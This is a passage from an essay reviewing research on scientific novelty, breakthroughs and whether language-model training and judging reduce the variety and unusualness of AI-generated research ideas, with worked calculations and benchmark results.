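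The team summarised each paper by its median z, which measures how conventional most of its combinations are, and its 10th-percentile z, which measures how unusual its rarer ones are. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and only about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero, the team's threshold for having an atypical part. The table gives the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning they were in the top 5% for citations after eight years.

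| Most of the paper's combinations | With an atypical part | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the typical paper's | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

An unusual combination improves a paper's chances, but most successful papers don't have one. The papers most likely to succeed were highly conventional with a small atypical part, but they made up only 6.7% of papers, so they produced only about 12% of the hits. About half of the hits were conventional papers with no atypical part.

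Reference lists also show how scientists present an idea, which can differ from how they found it. Uzzi's team points out that Newton explained gravitation with accepted geometry, although he had relied on the calculus he had just developed. Some of the conventionality in these lists may be there to persuade readers.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used a stricter definition. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were harder to join. They followed the citations of 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 and found that the impact of novel papers was more uncertain. Recognition also came late, with novel papers less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. These papers usually appeared in less prestigious journals than one would expect.

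Greater uncertainty can be an advantage when you can make many attempts. Suppose a conventional idea is always worth 10, while a novel one has a 10% chance of being worth 60 and is otherwise worth nothing. The novel idea is worth only 6 on average, but 20 of them have an 88% chance of including at least one worth 60. A machine that needed few resources to produce and test each idea should therefore favour novel ones. But if its developers judged the ideas by early citations, they would tend to discard the best ones.

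### Joining ideas or replacing them

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, argue that breakthroughs usually replace a dominant idea, while recombination mostly extends existing ideas and so belongs to normal science. They point out that a microwave oven combined with a television would be novel but would replace neither. Their main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. It had only seven references, all to mainstream logic and mathematics, yet it replaced Kurt Gödel's symbolic approach with one based on machines.

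They measure displacement with the disruption index,

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. Most papers score close to zero, and a score above 0.02 is enough for the top 5%. The index agrees fairly well with expert opinion. In interviews, 20 researchers named papers that broke with earlier work, which averaged 0.21, and papers that developed it, which averaged −0.011.

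Li and colleagues found that among 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, those with more atypical combinations tended to be less disruptive, in every broad field, period and team size. They also compared two versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed it, in 2,461 cases. When the later version drew on more unusual sources, it tended to be less disruptive.

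A common criticism of the index is that it depends on citation habits. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite at least one of them. Suppose each paper that cites it has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the paper has 10 references, 82% of the papers citing it cite none of them, and D is 0.63 if we ignore c. If it has 40, only 45% cite none of them and D is −0.11, even though the idea is the same. Missing data inflate the score, because a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

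Li and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with another measure of novelty, the greatest difference in meaning between any two fields that a paper cites. But this difference also tends to be greater when the reference list is longer. The comparison of versions has the same weakness, because authors often add references when they revise. In one example, the list grew from 11 references to 47. The link between unusual sources and low disruption may therefore be partly due to the length of reference lists.

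The landmark papers don't clearly favour conventional sources either. Li and colleagues list 18, chosen by the researchers they interviewed or by the editors of *Nature*, and all 18 have positive disruption scores. Of the 17 with a score for atypicality, eight (47%) included atypical combinations, close to the 41% that Uzzi's team found among papers in general. So neither the presence nor the absence of an atypical combination is a good sign of a breakthrough. Disruption is a better sign, but nobody can calculate it until later papers have appeared, and it describes what happened to an idea rather than the thinking that produced it.

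The studies also disagree about timing. Li and colleagues find that atypical papers get a short burst of attention and disruptive ones have a longer influence, whereas Wang and colleagues find that novel papers are recognized late. This may be because Wang and colleagues use a more extreme definition, counting pairings that nobody has made before, while Li and colleagues count pairings that are rarer than chance.

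Li and colleagues suggest that language models, which learn what tends to occur together, are good at recombining existing ideas but poorly suited to replacing dominant ones. They didn't test this, and some of AI's mathematical results from late 2026 are evidence against it because they overturned what specialists had long believed.

### Whether AI makes distant ideas easier to join

Joining ideas from distant fields takes knowledge that few people have. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models economic growth on the assumption that AI helps with every combination of ideas, but most with distant ones. In its simulations, the rate of success is proportional to e^(−d/(1 + 2α)), where d is the distance between two ideas and α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. When α rises from 0 to 0.8, successes become 1.9 times as frequent at a distance of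 1 and 6.3 times at a distance of 3.

In the main simulation, companies attempt more distant combinations as AI does more of the work, until it performs about 80% of the tasks. After that they turn back towards closer ones. A distant success is worth more, but it also opens up more opportunities for rivals, who use AI to replace the innovator sooner. With other settings, the turning point comes at about 25%. If distant successes opened up no more opportunities than close ones, companies would keep attempting more distant combinations as automation increased.

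Competition therefore causes the turn towards closer ideas, while AI's special usefulness for distant ideas is an assumption of the model. The assumption is plausible, because a language model can explain an unfamiliar field to a researcher or search it for something relevant. But the evidence that Bazzichi and colleagues review is mixed. One study found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. After DeepMind released AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had previously been unavailable. In drug development, AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty, and companies needed deep knowledge of the field to filter out false leads.

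These studies mostly show which subjects people chose or how AI affected one industry, so they don't establish whether AI raises the success rate more for distant combinations than for close ones. A direct test would give researchers randomly chosen pairs of ideas, some close and some distant, and count the useful results with and without AI. The Riemann proof shows that an AI system can make a surprising connection, and AI research agents build many of their solutions from known parts, but neither provides that comparison.

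### Whether a breakthrough uses up ideas

If breakthroughs come from combining ideas, a field needs varied ideas to combine. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each AI breakthrough reduces this variety by drawing researchers towards the winning approach. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, a period that includes AlexNet (the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom), the transformer and large language models.

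One study measured attention by taking the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the words are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Of the roughly 919,000 moves researchers made between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. These changes look like the limit in Weitzman's model, where a field has more ideas than it can process.

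Lu and colleagues counted ideas by treating each noun as an idea. A noun becomes active when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and stops being active after three years below that threshold. After each breakthrough, the number of active nouns grew, levelled off, and then fell below the curve the team had fitted to the growth. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer, and another seems to have begun since large language models arrived. Structural biology showed a similar pattern after two of its own breakthroughs, including AlphaFold.

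Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary nouns long before 2017, so a count of new nouns would miss the best-known idea of the period. The team does report similar results with phrases. The fitted curves are also uncertain, because each has six adjustable parameters and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, contains only about six years of data. The database dates from December 2025 and probably lacked some of that year's papers, which would make the latest new terms look rarer than they were.

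The rise in concentration after 2017 is clearer than the exhaustion of ideas, but the cause of the rise is harder to establish. Money, computing power and the number of researchers all grew in the same years, and a comparison of three breakthroughs can't separate their effects. Lu and colleagues accept that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion, and that neither citations nor peer review can reliably identify the research that will lead to the next breakthrough. Neural networks, for example, were a minority interest for decades before they became the dominant approach.

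If Li and colleagues are right that breakthroughs come from close work on a dominant idea, thousands of people looking for weaknesses in the transformer may be more likely to produce its successor than the same people spread across many subjects. Unpopular ideas also remain in the literature after researchers stop working on them. A language model can use a method that nobody has cited for 30 years, so a narrow field may limit it less than it limits people, as long as the model doesn't favour ideas popular in its training data.

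### Which kind of idea the transformer was

The three usual examples of breakthroughs in AI follow different patterns. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combined deep reinforcement learning with a much older formula for comparisons, and developers added it to text prediction without replacing anything. The Chinchilla correction replaced one scaling rule with another. The transformer combined parts from work on translation and image recognition, and it also replaced the LSTM.

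Li and colleagues give the transformer paper a disruption score of 0.46, but they couldn't score its atypicality reliably, because their measure uses journals and the paper mostly cites conference papers. The disruption score is also questionable, because their data apparently leave out the 2015 work on residual networks, which the paper cites and from which it took its shortcut connections. They treat the LSTM paper as its most-cited reference, but the residual networks work has more citations. Including that work would lower the score, because many later papers cite both it and the transformer paper. The transformer also uses residual networks rather than replacing them.

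The boldest step was Uszkoreit's proposal to drop the recurrent network and keep only the attention. A count of new pairs would not include this step, because removing a part creates no new pair. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the team also had to mark each word's position for the model to work well. Someone who had only removed the recurrent network would probably have got a worse translator and might have given up on the idea.

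A machine could search for steps like this by trial and error. A design with 20 parts and 100 possible additions allows 20 single removals, 2,000 combinations of a removal and an addition, and 99,000 combinations of a removal and two additions. Testing 2,000 small models is feasible, and small tests would probably have been enough to show the transformer's advantage. In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, even a transformer with 2017-style parts needed only about a sixth of the LSTM's compute. An automated search in 2016 might therefore have found something like the transformer if its list of additions had included a way to mark word order.

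## Whether training pushes models toward conventional ideas

A language model in 2016 could have proposed dropping the recurrent network only if its training had left it a reasonable chance of producing that idea. Developers train a model in several stages, and each stage changes how likely the model is to produce unusual ideas. If the stages together reduce that likelihood to almost zero, the sceptic has a stronger case than premise 2 alone, because practice at well-specified tasks would then make a model worse at finding breakthroughs.

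### Imitation training

Training a model to imitate text minimises the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one in a million people who write about a problem suggests a particular idea, a model that imitates the text perfectly will suggest it about once in a million tries. The model therefore produces mostly conventional ideas, because they are the most common in the text, but it can still produce rare ones.

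Real models imitate imperfectly, and mistakes about rare ideas barely increase the measured error. If a model gives a one-in-a-million idea a chance of one in a billion, its average error rises by only about 0.000006.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether imitation makes a model's answers more alike than the text it learns from. They measured the chance that two answers to the same question match or, for computer programs, how similar two answers are on average. They divided the model's figure by the human figure, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On survey questions, three of the four small models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and training on enough real survey responses brought all four close to 1. On programming problems, the models began between 0.74 and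 1.64, so some were more varied than people, and further training moved them towards 1.

Imitation therefore has no built-in bias towards sameness. But this measure mostly reflects common answers, because an idea with probability p adds only p² to the chance that two answers match. A model could lose thousands of one-in-a-million ideas and still have a ratio very close to 1.

### A formula for training on rewards

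Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/b),

where b is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

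In principle, rewards can make a very rare idea common. Suppose an idea has a probability of one in a million and receives a reward 1 higher than everything else the model produces. If b is 0.1, the formula multiplies the idea's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears in about 2% of answers. That share is only 0.015% if b is 0.2, but 99.8% if b is 0.05.

However, the formula describes the end point of perfect training, while a real training run learns only from the answers it samples. A run of 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of containing the idea, and a 50% chance would take about 693,000 samples. If the idea never appears, its high reward has no effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning also provide no reward to learn from.

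GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is correct, it scores 3.9, but if eight are correct, each scores 1. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 fail, each scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

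Most such training also rewards only correctness, so an original proof and a textbook proof earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. If the textbook proof was 1,000 times as likely as the original one before training, it is still 1,000 times as likely afterwards.

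A weak penalty can make things worse. A model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives many different correct answers, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real networks tend to end up closer to always giving the same one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the penalty prevents such a collapse, because the formula leaves every option with a probability above zero. But that probability could be as low as one in a trillion, so the model could still almost never choose some of the options.

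### Raters and familiar text

In preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on what people like. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected that people like text that sounds familiar. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and used a model trained only by imitation to measure how typical each answer was. The more typical answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness.

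They describe the reward as the answer's true quality plus a × ln(old probability), where a is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a/b) × exp(true quality/b).

If a and b are equal, the exponent is 2, so an idea that was a tenth as common as an equally good rival becomes a hundredth as common. Unlike a reward for correctness, this bias suppresses unusual ideas even when they are as good as common ones.

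The size of the effect is less certain. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates a at 0.57 and 0.65, but it uses the average log-probability per word fragment, and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. Some raters may also have found the more conventional answer helpful for a good reason, such as that it was easier to follow.

### Which stage removes the most variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines how the variety of answers changes after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers to each question in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which has had only the initial imitation training.

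| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation of example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety came from a stage of imitation training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage and then learned from a broader mixture, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The choice of example text seems to matter at least as much as the training method. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

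Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues found that reduced variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, although the stories' variety had fallen by 63%.

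### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but that doesn't show whether it could solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems at k = 128.

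Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of tries and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. The average single-try success rate rises from 10.5% to about 40%. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model solves 96% of such problems on average and the trained model only 51%. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

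A base model might also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a single training run, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

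Other researchers replied that the training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling, according to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. With 64 tries at each, a base model solved all 29 problems that training had fixed, but in another experiment, 2,000 extra training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

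Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial task so that they would know everything the model had seen. A small transformer learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a single target letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had, so it needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each, but afterward it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries.

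In a repeat of the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model simplified logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, and correctly applied one shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required. The shortcuts were still combinations of steps the model had learned, and its training included easier problems that it could solve first.

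A success rate of one in 11,000 could also produce no successes in about 33,000 tries, so the experiment can't distinguish a missing ability from a very rare one. The distinction may not matter much for research. If training makes an idea appear in one answer in 50 instead of one in a million, the idea is new for practical purposes, even if the base model could have produced it eventually.

Small gains in reliability also compound over long arguments. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 37%. Reinforcement learning that only made single steps more reliable could therefore make a long proof feasible for the first time.

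In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening alone explains the gains. A sampling method that makes a base model's likely answers even likelier gave no consistent improvement on a difficult mathematics contest, while reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write most of each answer and used the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next words differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so greater accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety this much.

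### How similar models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. They scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, where 1 meant identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

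Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that any two answers to the same request will score as similar on this scale. Even pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. In the original data, 90% of the models' metaphors for time compared it to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons.

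People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but discarded the answers because they suspected AI had written most of them.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of similarity across models (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) and measures the share of each research proposal's content that did not appear in similar proposals. As a human baseline, papers published in 2026 scored 84% to 88%. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when the model chose its own subject, but 52% to 63% when it received assigned topics and could read earlier proposals. Much of the sameness therefore came from giving every copy of the model the same starting point.

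### Ways to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities, which made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when it was asked for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers works about as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for something unexpected made the most common metaphor less dominant but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

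Developers can also change the training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a correct answer the model gives 1% of the time gets 50 times the reward of one it gives half the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) instead proposes training the model again on the different correct solutions it has already found. On a mathematical task, a model trained this way solved 82% of problems within eight tries, compared with 21% for one trained with a strong penalty, which preserved more variety. Both methods are better at preserving unusual solutions than at finding new ones.

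Evolutionary search can reach ideas that a model would almost never produce in one answer. A program keeps a pool of candidate solutions, a language model alters them, and the program keeps the best results along with some that differ from the rest. If a solution needs ten changes and each has a 1% chance, a single answer has a one in 10^20 chance of containing them all. If each change raises the score, an evolutionary search can find them one at a time in about 1,000 tries. The search works less well when a necessary step lowers the score at first. For example, removing the recurrent network probably would have lowered the score without a way to mark word order.

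TTT-Discover, a 2026 method, continues reinforcement learning on the one problem being solved. The goal is a single excellent solution instead of a high average score. This favours risky ideas, because over many tries, an approach that usually fails can still produce the best result.

Game-playing systems show that reinforcement learning can depart from human convention. AlphaGo Zero never imitated human games, so it had no human habits to overcome. It also played against itself, so even a badly played game had a winner and gave it something to learn from. By contrast, a language model working on an open research problem may fail at every attempt and learn nothing.

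### Convention among researchers

Human science rewards convention too. Wang and colleagues found that journals and early citations tend to undervalue novel papers. Computer scientists crowded into AI after the transformer, and researchers who need grants have reason to propose ideas that reviewers will recognise. A model should therefore be compared with working researchers, most of whom rarely propose anything radical.

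Researchers have the advantage of differing from one another. If each of 1,000 researchers has an independent 0.1% chance of pursuing a strange but valuable idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. If 1,000 copies of a model share the same inclinations, and there is a 0.1% chance that those inclinations favour the idea, the chance that at least one copy pursues it is only 0.1%. Each copy is as likely to pursue the idea as each researcher, but the group is far less likely to find it. Using models from several companies would help only to the extent that their blind spots differ, and Jiang and colleagues warn that overlapping training may limit that benefit.

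## Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

If a model produces one strange but valuable idea in every 1,000, someone still has to pick it out. Ruthenis argues that people always do this. The skill is a large part of research taste, the judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and what the results mean.

The Chinchilla correction shows the separate parts of this skill. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a problem when they questioned an accepted scaling rule, and an approach when they decided to fit new curves to a large set of training runs. They then designed the runs and used the results to work out where the old rule was wrong. Experimental taste is the narrower skill of designing and interpreting experiments on a problem already chosen. The tests in this section mostly use written proposals or abstracts, so they measure how well a judge chooses problems and approaches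 but provide little evidence of experimental taste.

### The value of good selection

Selection matters most when a laboratory has far more ideas than it can test. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, with values drawn from a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, and can test only ten. If it picks ten at random, the best is worth about 5. A judge who could reliably reject the worst 90%, but could not rank the rest, would raise this to about 22, the same gain as making every idea 4.6 times as valuable. A perfect judge would find the best of the 1,000, worth about 100. A laboratory with ordinary ideas and a good judge can therefore do better than one that has much better ideas but picks among them at random.

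Researchers usually score a judge of ideas by how often it prefers the better of two. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports scores of 60% for the best AI model and 77% for human experts on a test of this kind, which Anthropic published in August. Small differences in these scores add up over many comparisons. In a knockout tournament between 1,024 ideas, for example, the best idea has to win ten matches. If the judge has the same chance of being right in every match, the best idea wins the tournament 0.1% of the time when the judge guesses, 0.6% when its score is 60%, and 7.3% when its score is 77%.

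### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers to each write a proposal, on one of seven topics, for a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and ranked them by comparing pairs. Only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

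On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were too close to separate, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. When one of the researchers picked from the model's ideas by hand instead of using the model's ranking, the overall score rose to 5.34. Only 17 of the 49 hand-picked ideas were also in the model's selection. Better selection therefore seems to have raised the overall score more than the model's originality did. The human writers did not submit their best ideas. 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot, and the writers on average placed their submission in the top 43% of their past ideas.

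The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared the ideas each group rated best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. The same judge could tell accepted conference submissions from rejected ones 71.4% of the time, even when they were presented as proposals. Conference reviewers, who see the results, also agree with one another more often, so their decisions may be easier to predict.

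Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from AI and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about it. At the study's pay rates, this cost about $2,660 per idea, plus computing, compared with $25 for a review of a written idea in the first study. Another 58 researchers reviewed the finished projects blind.

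| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with slightly higher scores, but when each idea is counted once, the difference could be due to chance. The study shows that the AI ideas' early advantage disappeared, but not whether the human ideas were better.

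The people who carried out the projects made about three changes per project, all to details of the experiments, so the drop did not come from altered ideas. In six AI projects they swapped an expensive study using human raters for an automatic one, but leaving those six out did not change the result. The reviewers, however, had more information when they judged finished projects. Many had assumed from the proposals that the methods would work, and now they could see how well each method had worked, what resources it needed and which comparisons were missing. The selection method may also have contributed. The model had picked its entries from thousands of candidates because they looked good, which favours ideas that look better than they are.

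The human ideas held up even though reviewers had rated them lower at first, possibly because the researchers had already dropped the ideas they expected to fail. If so, they exercised much of their judgment before they wrote anything down, and a test in which a judge only chooses between finished proposals would not measure it. The study covered only prompting methods that one person could try within three months, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

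### Comparing a model with a whole field

In November 2026 Zhong and colleagues introduced IdeaTaste, a benchmark that compares AI proposals with the work that researchers later published. It covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six language models searched the literature available in these areas at the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

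They compared the documents' citations and ideas. Citation similarity is the number of references two documents share divided by the number of distinct references across the two. If each cites 20 works and they share five, the similarity is 5/35, or 14%. For ideas, one model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which of these five parts matched. Rarer matches counted for more. If a fraction p of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part's weight is −log₂ p, so the weight is 2 when a quarter of papers match and 5 when one in 32 does.

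The human baseline is how similar the 2026 papers are to one another. The AI proposals reached about 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. Close matches are uncommon even among human papers. The other human papers matched an average of 12.3% of a paper's weighted content, and the AI proposals matched about 2.2%.

The human authors had an advantage because they could read new work during 2026, which the models could not search. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals raised their scores only slightly. The four newer models reached only 14% of the human level on ideas, even though they might have seen some of the papers, while the two models trained before 2026 reached 26%.

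The models were much better at finding the field's subjects than its solutions. In automated research, one group of proposals covered about 95% of the tasks that people worked on and 91% of the methods they used, weighted by how often they came up, but only half of the pairings of a task with a method. For example, one human paper addressed the problem of running mixture-of-experts models on devices with too little memory to hold all their parts. Its solution was to retrain the model to reuse the parts it had just loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem tried to predict which parts the model would need next, without changing the model itself. Another proposal by the same AI model did find the human solution.

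Eleven experienced reviewers also rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing the source. On a 100-point scale, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for those that had one, and scored lower for feasibility. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities people overlooked.

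The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. Matched and unmatched proposals received similar overall ratings, 39.2 and 37.9, and each group had only 48 documents. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as coming from an AI, which may have affected their ratings. People also tend to publish projects that worked, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the leading models could do.

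### Whether a breakthrough would match

Agreement with a research community is a questionable standard even for ordinary work. Llama 4 Scout matched human ideas more often than any other model in IdeaTaste, yet its proposals received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and scored 46.9, close to the human papers. Zhong and colleagues accept that a match is not a sign of merit, and they use "taste" to mean what a community chooses, whether or not it chooses well.

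The standard has a further weakness for breakthroughs because it counts every paper equally. The machine-learning-systems area has 5,188 papers from 2026, so fully anticipating the most important one would add only about 0.02 percentage points to a model's score. If premise 1 of the sceptical argument is right, that paper could be worth more than thousands of the others.

The comparison would be fairer if researchers repeated it later. A 2016 proposal to build a translator from self-attention alone would have matched very little of the work published in 2017, but much of the work published in 2020, after the transformer had spread. Zhong and colleagues mention HindSight, a 2026 method by Bo Jiang that scores individual ideas by their later impact. With any such method, researchers must wait years to identify a slow success, and by then the model that proposed it will be obsolete.

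Still, a low score is some evidence of poor taste. Most ideas that a field ignores deserve to be ignored, so if a model seldom finds the approaches that competent researchers choose, it takes other evidence to show that its own are better.

### Predicting which proposal experts prefer

TASTE measures whether a model prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and four researchers from a group of ten scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

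At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The human score therefore applies only to clear cases, and two experts judging an ordinary pair of proposals may agree little more often than they would by chance.

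Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. If all 19 had guessed at random, the top score would typically have been about 60% too. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. It scored only 48% when it reasoned less, and more reasoning brought a similar improvement when it rated proposals one at a time.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, not far below the human score of 76%, but only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. It often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although judges were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised its score to 47%. The low score seems to reflect a habit from being trained to follow instructions more than an inability to judge research, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

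The models also gave novelty little weight. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12. So the models could recognise novelty about as the experts did, but it barely affected their choices. Similarly, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts' reviews do. If the fault lies in how models weigh what they notice, better instructions or training might correct it.

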